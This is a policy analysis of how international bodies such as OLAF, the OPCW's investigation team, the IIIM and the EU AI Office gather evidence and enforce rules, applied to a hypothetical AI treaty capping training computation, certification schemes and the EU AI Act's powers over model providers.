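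In a recent case, OLAF traced about 865,000 electric bicycles that importers had brought through the Greek port of Piraeus under false descriptions, evading €322 million in duties. When it saw signs of organised crime, it reported the case to the EPPO, and the two offices then worked in parallel.

According to Bursa's *European Court of Auditors*, an account of a later audit, the EPPO tells OLAF very little about its criminal investigations, so OLAF misses chances to protect EU money while a trial is pending.

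An AI treaty could copy the EPPO only among states willing to let a foreign colleague supervise their prosecutors. When EU members agreed to this, they already shared a budget, a parliament and a supreme court, none of which the United States and China share.

### Syria: how investigators got round a veto

In 2014 Russia and China blocked the referral of Syria to the International Criminal Court. The next year, however, the Security Council, with Russia's vote, created a joint inquiry by the UN and the OPCW to name those responsible for gas attacks in Syria. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Blames Syrian Air Force for Douma Attack* reports that the inquiry found the Syrian government had used sarin, a nerve agent, in April 2017 and chlorine repeatedly, and that it blamed Islamic State for using mustard gas. Russia then vetoed the inquiry's renewal, and it closed in November 2017.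 In 2024 Russia ended the North Korea panel, also by vetoing its renewal.

Other governments had by then turned to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In December 2016 it voted 105 to 15, with 52 abstentions, to create the International, Impartial and Independent Mechanism, or IIIM. The IIIM collects and preserves evidence of serious crimes in Syria and prepares case files for courts that have jurisdiction over them. Russia argued that the Assembly had exceeded its powers. That objection is rather weak, because the IIIM only accepts what people and governments choose to give it. The Assembly could not have created a prosecutor who issues binding orders to states, because it has no such authority to delegate.

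The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention also acted without the UN Security Council. Until 2018 the OPCW's fact-finding mission in Syria could report that an attack had happened but not who had carried it out. In June 2018 the parties voted 82 to 24 to have the OPCW's secretariat identify the perpetrators. The secretariat set up the Investigation and Identification Team, which started work in June 2019 and has published five reports.

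| Report | Attack | Chemical | Held responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Ltamenah, March 2017 (three attacks) | Sarin twice, chlorine once | Syrian air force |
| April 2021 | Saraqib, February 2018 | Chlorine | Syrian air force |
| January 2023 | Douma, April 2018 | Chlorine | Syrian air force |
| February 2024 | Marea, September 2015 | Sulfur mustard | Islamic State |
| January 2026 | Kafr Zeita, October 2016 | Chlorine | Syrian air force |

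The team names a perpetrator when it has "reasonable grounds" to believe that the person or group was responsible. This is the usual standard for international fact-finding and is well below the proof beyond reasonable doubt generally required for a criminal conviction. The team cannot assign criminal responsibility or make a final finding that a state broke the Convention (OPCW, 2026). The team also cannot compel anyone to hand over material.

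The Kafr Zeita investigation gathered detailed evidence without that power. The team could name 35 people injured when a yellow gas cylinder hit a valley near a hospital. One expert calculated from the damage that the cylinder struck the ground at about 120 metres a second. Another ran more than 40,000 simulations of falling cylinders, which left only a helicopter or a very low-flying aeroplane as possible sources. Twenty witnesses had seen or heard a helicopter, and the rebels had no aircraft. Satellite images of nearby airbases and accounts from witnesses and former pilots pointed to Hama Airbase.

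The team still could not establish who gave the order. It had asked the Assad government for information and received no reply. Syria first cooperated with one of the team's investigations in 2025, after Assad had fallen and almost nine years after the attack.

The parties still decided whether to punish Syria. In April 2021, just over a year after the team's first report, they voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend its rights, as Asharq Al-Awsat reported. Syria lost its vote in the OPCW's two decision-making bodies and could no longer stand for the governing council or hold office (Security Council Report's *OPCW C-25/DEC.9*). No member had received this penalty before. Reuters' *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (2026) calls it largely symbolic, which seems right, since Assad's government kept being outvoted and had little use for its vote.

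### From a gas cylinder to a courtroom

The team knew that courts might one day use its material, so it kept records to a higher standard than a diplomatic report needs. A chain of custody is the record of everyone who has held an item. Staff at the OPCW laboratory check each sample's code and seal number, divide the sample, and send the parts under new seals to two independent laboratories. They also send control samples, some containing the chemical in question and some without it, to detect careless work. Each receiving laboratory checks the seals again before it opens anything.

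The OPCW did not receive the Kafr Zeita cylinder until April 2017, six months after the attack. This gap in the chain of custody allowed Syria's defenders to argue that somebody had staged the scene in the meantime. The team answered with photographs taken about fifteen hours after the attack, which showed a red-brown colour on the broken brass valve. Chlorine gas produces this colour and later corrosion hides it, so it was very unlikely that anyone had planted an old cylinder. Other evidence can therefore make up for a break in custody, but in this case the team needed several laboratories and a good deal of luck.

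The team keeps digital files on a network with no outside connection. Staff can open only the records their job requires, and the system records every access in a log that nobody can alter or delete. When the team interviews a witness through an interpreter, translators later prepare a full transcript to catch mistakes. The team refuses to pay organisations that put it in touch with witnesses, and it requires them to confirm that nobody has pressured the witnesses to talk.

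The team passes its material to the IIIM, which works with national courts. By 31 January 2026 the IIIM had received 544 requests for help from 17 jurisdictions, according to its *Report of the International, Impartial and Independent Mechanism* (2026). The requests concerned 362 investigations and prosecutions, and the IIIM had assisted with 259 of them. Its staff search the archive, find and interview witnesses, and sometimes testify.

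Several of these cases have ended in convictions. A Swedish court convicted a woman of genocide against the Yazidis, a religious minority that Islamic State tried to destroy, and a Belgian court gave a man a life sentence for similar crimes. French judges have issued arrest warrants for Assad and former senior officials over chemical attacks (IIIM's *Bulletin N° 14* (2025)), but Assad lives in Russia.

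The IIIM does not hand over everything it holds. A source can limit who receives its material, and some witnesses would be in danger if their names reached the wrong government. The IIIM's rules also allow sharing only where the trial would be fair and the defendant could not face the death penalty. The death penalty rule is now a problem because Syria's new government wants to try Assad's officials itself, and Syrian law still allows executions.

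The IIIM also still has older problems. Its regular budget has not risen since 2020. It has paused a case file on attacks in 2017 because it needs Syrian archives, witnesses inside the country and more material from the OPCW. In early 2026 it was still waiting for permission to open an office in Damascus.

A similar team in Iraq, UNITAD, closed after a dispute with the host government. The Security Council created it in 2017, after Iraq asked for help collecting evidence against Islamic State. Iraq had no law against genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity, so its courts tried suspects for terrorism and often sentenced them to death. UNITAD therefore withheld some evidence from those courts. Iraqi officials complained that it shared more with foreign prosecutors, and in 2023 the government insisted that the team close the following year.

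UNITAD closed in September 2024, although its head had warned that the work would not be finished. The UN kept the archive, but foreign prosecutors lost access to the specialists who knew what was in it. Some witnesses had agreed to speak to a UN team but not to let Iraqi courts have their statements, so somebody would have to trace them and ask for permission. A treaty that creates an AI inspectorate should settle in advance who inherits its evidence and who will answer requests for it.

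### Securing evidence of a forbidden training run

No international body is known to have collected evidence of a forbidden training run for a court. The lessons that Wasil and colleagues draw for AI mostly concern verification and governance. It is well understood how computers store and delete files, but how an AI inspectorate should secure those files is an inference from the Syrian, Iraqi and European cases, and no court has tested that inference.

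The invented company from earlier, which broke a cap of 10^25 FLOP in state B, shows why investigators would want several kinds of record. Engineers estimate the computation behind a standard language model like this:

computation ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of weights in the model and D is the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in its training data. If the model has 200 billion weights and the company's logs record 13 trillion tokens, the formula gives about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, the same total as the earlier calculation from the number of chips and their running time.

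Suppose a manager edits the logs to show 5 trillion tokens. The first estimate falls to 6 × 10^24, safely under the cap, while the chip records still give 1.6 × 10^25. The company would have to explain the difference, which nobody would know about without the chip records. There might be an innocent explanation, because the same chips could have run failed experiments or served customers. The formula is also wrong for models that use only some of their weights on each token, unless N counts only those weights.

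The timings in this table are inferences from how quickly each kind of evidence can disappear.

| Evidence | How it can be lost or altered | What to do first |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of chip memory | Disappear when the power goes off | Copy before shutdown, if that takes only minutes |
| Training logs | Software overwrites old entries, and an administrator can edit them | Copy within hours |
| Model weights | The operator can delete them or send a copy abroad | Secure a copy the same day and block outgoing connections |
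| Chip and power records | The company can alter its own, but suppliers have theirs | Order all the suppliers to keep them at the same time |
| Staff testimony | Memories fade, and employers can put pressure on staff | Interview people separately within days |

When State B's police arrived, they would have to decide whether to cut the power, which would stop the run but also erase the working memory. They would lose little by doing so if the software had recently saved a copy of the model to disk. If the system seemed dangerous, stopping it would matter more than preserving evidence for the trial.

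A regulator can also order a company to keep its records, as the European Commission did with X's records about its chatbot Grok. Such an order costs little and requires no on-site inspection. It suits companies with a reputation and other business to protect. A company that already expects prosecution may treat the order as a warning and start deleting records, so inspectors would do better to copy its logs before announcing anything.

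To show that a copy has not changed, investigators can use a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single character produces a different fingerprint. Both sides sign a record of the hash on the day of the copy, and years later an expert can recalculate the hash from the copy in court and compare it with the record. This works much like the OPCW's numbered seals.

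A hash cannot show that the log was true when it was written. A treaty could reduce this problem by requiring developers to send the secretariat a hash of their logs every day during training. The secretariat would learn no trade secrets from the hashes. A dishonest company would have to invent a consistent false log during the run, before it knew which chip records or witnesses might contradict it.

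The weights need more protection than other evidence, because anyone who copies them has the forbidden model. An inspectorate that kept such models would be an obvious target for spies. It could instead leave an encrypted copy under seal in the host state, with the secretariat and the host each holding half of the key. The host could not decrypt the copy alone, though it could still destroy it.

Whistleblower schemes sometimes offer rewards, and a defence lawyer would certainly ask a staff engineer how much they had earned by testifying. The OPCW avoids this problem by refusing to pay for help. Rewards may still be worth offering to detect violations, but prosecutors would then need logs or a second witness to support the engineer's account.

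Rules of evidence differ between countries, but most prosecutors would need at least the following before a trial:

- The run was already a crime under national law when it happened. The cap has to appear in that law as well as in the treaty, or the case will join the 22% of OLAF's dismissals where no national offence existed.
- The inspectors collected the material lawfully. In the United States, that could mean having the right warrant before they enter.
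- Somebody can authenticate the files. American federal courts have accepted a qualified person's written certificate that two hashes match since 2017, provided the other side gets notice and a chance to challenge it.
- The defence can test the evidence. Its experts might need supervised access to the logs and perhaps even to the weights.

Inspectors can also spoil a prosecution by having too much power. In the 1980s British government inspectors questioned Ernest Saunders, the head of the brewer Guinness, about a corrupt takeover. The law obliged him to answer, and prosecutors used his answers to help convict him. In 1996 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that this made his trial unfair.

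An AI treaty will probably require engineers to answer inspectors' questions, because inspectors need quick answers about a system that may be dangerous. In Europe at least, prosecutors could be unable to use those answers against the engineers who gave them. The safest arrangement would be to keep the answers out of the criminal file and have national police question suspects again, with a lawyer present and a right to stay silent.

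## The first designs for an international AI body, 2023 and 2024

In 2023 researchers began to publish detailed plans for an international AI body. Such a body could inspect data centres itself, as the IAEA inspects nuclear plants, or leave companies to national regulators and check only the regulators. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) made the fullest case for checking the regulators. Its proposed International AI Organization would certify countries, not companies. A country with weak regulation would lose access to other countries' markets and chips. Aviation, shipping and banking have similar arrangements.

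The plan covers only civilian AI, which excludes only systems built under a state's direct authority for sensitive purposes such as defence or intelligence. Trager and colleagues wanted to start there because arms control is slow and private companies were leading the field. In 2022 American companies invested about $47 billion in AI, compared with about $3 billion from the US government. But the exception leaves a large loophole, because a government could move a forbidden project into its defence ministry.

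### From a standard to a lost certificate

The scheme has six steps:

1. Standards: the organisation writes minimum rules with national regulators and companies. Trager and colleagues sketch three licences. One is for models that take more than, say, 10^24 FLOP to train, one for the companies that train them, and one for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips.
2. National law: each country puts the rules into its own law and gives a regulator the job of inspecting and punishing companies.
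3. Audit: the organisation checks whether the law meets the standard and whether the regulator can enforce it.
4. Certification: a country that passes gets a certificate.
5. Loss of certification: a country that stops meeting the standard loses it.
6. Trade restrictions: other countries refuse goods whose supply chains include AI from the uncertified country, and stop selling it chips and other inputs.

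The invented company trained a model with 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP on 5,000 chips in state B. Under these rules, the data centre, the company and the model would all have needed licences from B, so B's regulator would have had three chances to catch the training run. The organisation would ask why the regulator failed and might withdraw B's certificate, but it would not enter the data centre or fine anyone. If it withdrew the certificate, the forbidden model would still exist, and every AI company in B would lose foreign customers, including those that had obeyed the law.

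Trager and colleagues had a good reason to keep international inspectors out of the leading companies. Inspectors who can judge whether a model is safe may also learn how to build it, and some governments would join the organisation partly to gain that knowledge. Small countries could ask the organisation to monitor their companies, but they would still impose the penalties themselves.

This protects secrets, but the countries with the most dangerous systems would inspect themselves. Trager and colleagues quote Hans Blix, the former head of the IAEA, who compared nuclear inspectors to a lift inspection company. A sign saying the owner of the house had inspected the lift would be less convincing than one from the company. They use the remark to recommend the monitoring service for small countries, but it applies at least as well to the United States and China.

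They also say little about how a country would lose its certificate, such as what majority the decision would need or how long the country would have to fix the problem. They suggest reserving seats on the governing board for the countries with the most advanced AI, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology. Unless the rules forbade it, those countries would vote on their own certificates.

The organisation proposed in *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* (Harack, 2024) may not need a treaty, which the paper lists among the plan's benefits. The penalties come from national trade laws, so nobody has to give the organisation a power to punish, and it could even be a private non-profit body.

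### Optional and compulsory trade restrictions

Harack distinguishes a basic and a strong version of the scheme. In the basic version, each member decides for itself whether to restrict trade with uncertified countries. In the strong version, a country must write the restrictions into its own law before it can get a certificate.

Collective punishment is usually difficult because each government would rather leave it to the others. Restricting trade hurts the country that does it, while every member benefits if the offender gives in. The basic version doesn't change this, but in the strong version, a member that keeps trading with the offender breaks a condition of its own certificate and risks losing access to markets itself. Trager and colleagues therefore argue that governments would have to act together to avoid punishing an offender.

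An invented example can test the claim. Ten countries belong to the scheme, and one loses its certificate. Each of the other nine would lose 18 points of trade by cutting off the offender. A member that refuses to do so loses its certificate too, and with it 5 points of trade with every country that still enforces the rules. Each enforcing country also loses 5 points, because it has to cut off the refuser as well. A member would then face these choices:

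| Other members that refuse | Loss from enforcing | Loss from refusing | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 40 | Enforce |
| 1 | 23 | 35 | Enforce |
| 2 | 28 | 30 | Enforce |
| 3 | 33 | 25 | Refuse |

The claim holds up to a point, because no government gains by refusing alone. In the basic version, a refuser would lose nothing, and every member would be tempted to refuse. But if three governments refuse together, the other six do better by refusing too. Each refusal makes it less harmful for the next government to refuse and more harmful to stay loyal, so a minority can bring down the scheme.

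The example also assumes that the organisation always decertifies a refuser. If the chance of that were only 50%, a lone refuser would expect to lose 20 points, barely more than the 18 it saves. Below 45%, it would gain by refusing. The strong version therefore still depends on *a*, the chance in the deterrence formula that somebody acts on a finding. Moving the decision from nine governments to one governing board is an improvement, but the decision is still difficult.

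Another advantage, not reflected in the numbers, is that once the restrictions are in national law, enforcement is the default and a government needs political effort to stop it. A third of the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention still lack complete laws. The strong version would deal with this problem too, because such countries could not get a certificate. However, many trade laws let ministers grant exemptions, which a government could use to stop enforcing the restrictions without much publicity.

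The best precedent is probably the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer. It required its parties to ban imports of the listed chemicals from countries outside the treaty, and every UN member eventually joined. Other conditions also helped. Industry was developing substitutes for the chemicals, a fund helped poorer countries pay for the change, and the United States, one of the largest producers, wanted the treaty. Trager and colleagues also cite a study which found that treaties enforced through trade or finance were the most likely to achieve their aims. The study doesn't prove that the penalties caused this success, because governments may accept such penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to keep.

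### If the offender makes the chips or the models

In the invented example, suppose the offender supplies something the others badly need, so that each would lose 45 points instead of 18 by cutting it off. A member loses at most 40 by refusing, so every member would refuse without consulting anyone, and the strong version would be no better than the basic one.

AI development depends on a small number of suppliers. *Global Governance of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence* (Llerena, 2023) notes that the companies behind the best AI chips are mostly in the United States or allied countries, and that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates their manufacture. Trager and colleagues reproduce a count of significant AI systems from 2022 in which the United States has 16, Britain 8 and China 3.

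Losing its certificate would hurt the United States a great deal, because members would have to give up American models and Taiwan would have to stop shipping American companies the chips they designed. But the United States could retaliate by withholding chip designs and software, and Taiwan depends on American military support, so Taiwan's government seems unlikely to comply. If Taiwan lost its certificate, members would be punishing the supplier of chips for their own data centres.

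Trager and colleagues concede that if a few key markets left, others could follow, reducing the strong version to the basic one or ending the scheme altogether. A milder penalty might survive better. Members could refuse new models from the offender but leave existing contracts alone, just as the FAA lets airlines from badly regulated countries keep their existing flights. However, a milder penalty gives the offender less reason to change.

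The import ban is also very broad. A car might contain software that an AI model helped to write, and a customs officer could not tell which model. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods and that export control systems would have to develop further. In practice, members would probably restrict AI services and chips and ignore most other products.

### Would trade law allow the restrictions?

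World Trade Organization (WTO) rules generally forbid members from banning one another's goods or treating some members worse than others. Trager and colleagues note some doubt about whether the rules cover AI. Even if they do, they allow exceptions for measures necessary to protect human life or health and for a state's essential security interests.

A state relying on the health exception would have to pass a "necessity test", which weighs four things:

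- how important the state's aim is
- how much the restriction contributes to that aim
- how badly it restricts trade
- whether a less restrictive measure is reasonably available.

Trager and colleagues think trade law would probably allow the AI restrictions if they really reduced the risk. It would help that the restrictions followed an agreed international standard, because trade law gives such standards a lot of weight.

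This is a little too optimistic about the less restrictive measure. The scheme would shut out a careful company because its government regulates badly, and an opponent could argue that members should test the company's product instead. A similar argument succeeded at the WTO in 1998, against a United States ban on shrimp from countries it had not certified as protecting sea turtles. The appeal judges accepted the ban's aim but ruled against how the United States applied it, partly because it kept out shrimp from uncertified countries even if they were caught with turtle-safe nets. The United States made its rules more flexible and offered to negotiate, and the judges accepted the revised version in 2001.

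A scheme that certifies countries can therefore be lawful. An AI scheme would be more likely to survive a legal challenge if companies in uncertified countries could still submit their models for testing, but those companies would then have less reason to press their governments for better regulation.

The WTO's security exception covers action that a state "considers necessary", but for most goods it applies only in war or another emergency in international relations. In 2019 a WTO panel held that judges can check whether such an emergency exists, so a general worry about AI might not be enough. A ruling against a state might have little practical effect, because the WTO's appeal body lost its quorum in December 2019 and governments have since blocked rulings by appealing to it.

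As of late 2026, no government appears to have founded the organisation or certified another country's AI regulation. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* still cite the proposal, however.

### A treaty with a cap and no inspectors

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) contains a complete treaty text of fourteen articles. The treaty would ban AI systems above 10^24 FLOP, the level at which Trager and colleagues would start to require a licence. Developers of systems between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP would have to show that they follow safety rules. The ban covers the training, possession and use of both civilian and military systems. It would therefore have outlawed models already in use, since outside estimates put OpenAI's GPT-4, released that March, at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

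The articles divide the work as follows:

| Task | Who does it | Article |
|---|---|---|
| Ban systems above the cap and regulate those just below it | Each state | II |
| Monitor developers and investigate credible threats | Each state | II |
| Report suspected developers to the Security Council | Each state | II |
| Stop a training run or withdraw a dangerous model | Each state, under an emergency plan that it has tested | IV |
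| Declare large stocks of advanced chips | Each state | V |
| Investigate inside a state from outside | Independent evaluators, once states have agreed on a protocol | V |
| Verify compliance and adjust the thresholds | An international agency, once states have agreed to create one | VI |
| Settle disputes | The states concerned, by negotiation or other peaceful means | XII |

The treaty leaves almost everything to national governments. States promise only to negotiate in good faith about the agency and the outside evaluators, so the treaty could be in force for years without either. The treaty does not specify who decides whether a state has broken the rules, and it sets no penalties. Article V merely requires each state to take "appropriate measures" to enforce the treaty.

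If a government had ordered the forbidden run itself, Article II would require it to report its own project to the Security Council. Article VIII also obliges other states to report suspected violations and sets up a hotline between leaders. But any response would depend on the Council, where the United States or China could veto it.

The emergency plans in Article IV are the most useful part of the draft because they address how quickly a dangerous run must be stopped. States must show that they can detect such a run and stop it before it crosses the cap or immediately afterwards. The invented company's 5,000 chips together perform 2 × 10^18 operations a second, so they would reach 10^24 operations in less than six days. A committee of governments is unlikely to meet and vote that fast, but B's own police could cut the power. Any AI treaty could copy this article, and regular tests would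 show other states whether the plan worked.

The treaty takes effect 60 days after a second state ratifies it, so two countries with no AI industry could bring it into force without restricting any leading developer. A state can withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, but it must give six months' notice. A 90-day training run that started on the day of the notice would be a breach because it would finish before the withdrawal took effect, though a government willing to leave the treaty might not care.

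No state appears to have adopted the text. Its central idea, a limit on computation, returned in the draft treaties on superintelligence in 2025.

### Five security agreements compared

By 2024 there were many proposals for an AI body but little systematic work on how such bodies behave. To help address this, Wasil and colleagues compared five agreements on dual-use technologies, which have both civilian and military uses. For each agreement, they examined its purpose, the powers it grants, who governs it, and what happened when a state seemed to break it.

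| Agreement | Who checks | How states decide | Main breach described |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA safeguards | The agency's inspectors | The Board votes | Iran's secret nuclear programme |
| START treaties on long-range nuclear weapons | The United States and Russia inspect each other | Both must agree | Russia stopped inspections |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | OPCW inspectors | The council usually needs two-thirds | Syria's chemical attacks |
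| Wassenaar Arrangement on exports of arms and dual-use goods | Nobody | All must agree | Russia blocked updates to the control lists |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Nobody | Conferences of the parties | The Soviet Union's secret weapons programme |

Their main conclusion was that an AI agreement needs strong verification. Their most striking evidence is the Soviet Union, which joined the biological weapons treaty and then employed more than 50,000 people on a secret programme that produced anthrax and smallpox for use in weapons. The treaty had no inspectors, and other governments learned how large the programme was only after two of its scientists defected, in 1989 and 1992.

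Wasil and colleagues also recommended giving the leading AI powers a say alongside regional representation, letting rules change with the technology, protecting secrets, and sharing benefits to attract members. They warned that requiring consensus can stop an agreement's members from acting. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, for example, cannot expel Russia because they have no procedure for it and states friendly to Russia would object.

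Five famous cases can show that something is possible and how it happened. The Soviet programme alone proves that a state can hide such a large violation from its treaty partners. The cases also help drafters find weak points, such as the lack of an expulsion rule.

The case studies cannot show how often agreements fail, or which features make them succeed. Wasil and colleagues looked for a breach in every case and found one, even in the three agreements with inspectors, so the cases don't allow a comparison between agreements that worked and agreements that didn't. The chemical and biological weapons treaties come closest to a fair test of inspection, because they ban similar weapons and only the chemical treaty has inspectors. But biological weapons are also easier to hide, because a laboratory can grow bacteria from a tiny sample, while an army needs tonnes of nerve gas.

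The United States rejected an inspection system for biological weapons in 2001. Wasil and colleagues attribute this in one place to worries about companies' secrets and in another to American doubts that the inspections would catch cheats. Both reasons played a part, but the first suggests that AI inspectors should see less, and the second that they should see more.

The choice of security agreements also left out agreements on aviation and money laundering, where countries lose business if they regulate badly. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether the certification scheme would work. A better test would use a larger group of agreements, chosen before anyone looked at how they turned out, and include some that states have mostly kept.

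### Why the UN's advisers did not recommend an agency

In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General set up a High-level Advisory Body on AI, with 39 members from 33 countries, according to the United Nations. Its tasks included considering a new international agency. While the group was working, TIME reported that its co-chair Carme Artigas had warned that such recommendations would become insignificant unless they eventually became binding.

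The final report, which the United Nations (2024) released on 19 September, did not propose binding powers. The advisers wrote that the case for an agency with "reporting, monitoring, verification and enforcement powers" had not yet been made, and that governments had little appetite for an expensive new organisation. They proposed only what the UN could realistically do within a year. Their reasons were timing and politics, and they did not argue that such an agency would fail.

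They even described what might change their minds. According to the United Nations report, governments could reconsider if:

- developers might soon build AI that nobody could control or contain
- somebody deployed systems that investigators could not trace to a person, company or state
- AI systems showed signs of superintelligence.

The advisers themselves warned that a response might come too late if governments waited for a threat to emerge. Their account of chemical weapons law runs from the Hague Conventions of 1899 to the treaty of 1993. Negotiating an AI agency would surely take less than 94 years, but even a few years would be too long if a developer were about to lose control of a system. It would be safer to negotiate the agency's powers in advance and leave only the decision to activate them for later.

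The report's possible functions for an agency are also milder than the phrase "enforcement powers" suggests. The agency could set safety standards, monitor dangerous systems, verify compliance, investigate incidents, report serious breaches, and "coordinate" accountability and emergency responses. Nothing on the list would let it fine a company or penalise a state, so it would be much like the IAEA or the OPCW.

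The advisers saw some merit in certification, and praised aviation's use of market access and the pressure that FATF creates without a treaty. But they pointed out that governments can easily separate civil aircraft and ships from military ones, and can't easily do the same with general-purpose AI. This is a serious objection to the plan of Trager and colleagues, which depends on treating civilian AI separately.

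The advisers recommended a small AI office in the UN Secretariat, an international scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue between governments, and several programmes to share standards, data, training and money. They did not recommend an agency. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the 40-member panel and the dialogue. The panel can assess the risks of AI but may not prescribe policy. Neither the panel nor the dialogue can inspect a data centre or find that a state has broken a rule.

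## The EU AI Act: a supranational regulator that can fine companies

The UN's advisers found little appetite for a world agency with enforcement powers, but the 27 members of the European Union had already agreed to give such powers to a common regulator. The EU AI Act, a 2024 law taking effect in stages, covers companies that sell AI in the EU, wherever they are based. It lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, demand a company's documents, test its AI, make it withdraw a product and fine it. Once the Commission has found a breach, it can act without having to persuade a security council or a national prosecutor.

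The Act treats models and systems separately. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can do many kinds of tasks. A system is the product people use, such as a chatbot or a program that sorts job applications, and it often contains a general-purpose model. The Commission alone supervises the providers of general-purpose models, through a department called the AI Office. National market surveillance authorities, which also check ordinary products such as toys, carry out most other investigations (JD Supra, *The EU AI Act*).

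### The Commission's powers over models

The duties of model providers began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. Providers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

Every provider must document its model and have a policy for respecting copyright, with some exceptions for open-source models. If a model has "systemic risk", its provider must also notify the Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 FLOP.

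The invented company's run of 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP would cross this threshold but would be legal in the EU, because the Act sets conditions for putting a powerful model on the market and does not ban training one. These conditions would generally not apply if the company never meant to offer the model in the EU, even if it trained the model on chips in Frankfurt.

The four articles that matter most for enforcement, Articles 91, 92, 93 and 101, are on the European Commission's website.

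| Article | What the Commission can do | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and other information | It must give its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline |
| 92 | Test the model, itself or through outside experts | The AI Office must first consult a board of national representatives. The documents must have been insufficient, or there must be a systemic risk to investigate |
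| 93 | Request changes, safety measures, market restrictions, withdrawal or recall | The measure must be necessary and appropriate |
| 101 | Fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The breach must be intentional or negligent, and the provider must have a chance to reply |

The word "request" makes these powers sound weaker than they are, because under Article 101 the Commission can fine a provider for ignoring one.

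Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can ask for access to a model's weights, its source code and the computers that run it. It can demand all the access the provider's own staff have, and more if the tests require it. It can also make the provider switch off any logging that would let the provider watch the tests. This is sensible because a provider that could see the test questions might adjust the model to pass them.

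Before fining a provider, the Commission sends it preliminary findings. The provider has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages. It receives the documents that the findings mention, with business secrets removed, and its outside lawyers and experts can normally see the rest of the file. Yassin Kadi had none of these protections when the EU froze his assets in 2001. The Commission can offer them to AI providers because it collects most of the evidence itself and does not depend on a foreign intelligence service.

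The Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. It can do so if the provider appears at first sight to have broken the Act and there is an urgent risk of serious damage. This is its fastest power, but it may also be the easiest to challenge, because the Commission wrote it into a procedural regulation and none of the four articles mentions interim measures. A provider could argue that the Commission gave itself a power the legislators did not grant. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already covers withdrawal. No court appears to have decided the point.

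In an example with invented figures, a developer with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion would face a maximum fine of €600 million. Its expected fine would be about €200 million (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 × €600 million), using the chances of detection, a finding and action in the top row of the earlier deterrence table. The developer might well accept that to be first with a better model. But if it sold €5 billion of services a year in the EU, it would have much more to fear from an order to withdraw the model. The order would also hurt European businesses that rely on the model, so the Commission might hesitate to issue it, as governments often hesitate to impose trade sanctions.

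### What moved to Brussels in 2026

National authorities have had wide powers over products for years. They can demand documents, inspect business premises without notice, buy samples under a false identity and take dangerous products off the market. For AI, each member state sets its own penalties within limits, which Sorena's *EU AI Act Enforcement* lists:

- up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for a banned practice, such as some kinds of social scoring
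- up to €15 million or 3% for breaking most other duties
- up to €7.5 million or 1% for giving the authorities false or incomplete information.

Large companies normally face the higher figure and small companies the lower one. The maximum fine for a banned chatbot is therefore more than twice that for a dangerous general-purpose model, which seems hard to justify if the model could do more harm.

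National enforcement of the Act has been slow to start. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, amended the Act in July 2026. It postponed the main rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, partly because member states were late in setting up their authorities.

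The same amendment moved some supervision from the member states to the AI Office. The original Act let the office supervise a system if the same company made both the system and the model inside it. Since 2 August 2026, the start date given in Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*, the office has been the only supervisor of such systems. Its authority now also covers systems and models made by different companies in the same group, and systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines.

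National authorities still supervise AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and AI used in critical infrastructure or the courts. They also keep certain systems provided by police forces, border agencies and financial institutions. In practice, the division looks like this:

| Example | Supervisor |
|---|---|
| A general-purpose model from OpenAI | The Commission, through the AI Office |
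| ChatGPT, which OpenAI builds on its own model | The AI Office |
| A chatbot inside a very large social network | The AI Office |
| A small company's homework tutor, built on OpenAI's model | A national authority for the tutor, the Commission for the model |
| A medical device that contains AI | A national authority |
| A travel agency's use of ChatGPT | A national authority |

The AI Office has stronger investigative powers over these systems than over models. It can enter a company's premises, copy its records, question its staff and seal rooms during the inspection. If the company resists, the national authority must help the Office and can call the police. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge may check that the search is not arbitrary or excessive but may not question whether it is necessary. An American judge considering a challenge inspection under the Chemical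 Weapons Convention would have much more freedom to refuse.

The articles on models contain no similar power to search a building. This gap matters less because most leading developers also sell a chatbot, and the AI Office can search for evidence about the chatbot. But it can search only premises in the EU. It cannot enter a data centre in Texas, just as Turkish police could not have entered France to arrest the officer of the *Lotus*.

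The office can also charge a daily penalty until a company obeys. The limit is clumsily worded, but the most natural reading is 5% of average daily turnover. For the developer with €20 billion in annual turnover, that would be about €2.7 million a day.

Within the EU, member states refer cases up to the AI Office. A national authority that suspects ChatGPT of breaking the rules can ask the office to investigate, and the office has up to four months to say whether it will. The hypothetical 90-day training run would have finished before that deadline. Companies that build products on someone else's model can also complain, through a channel described in the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026).

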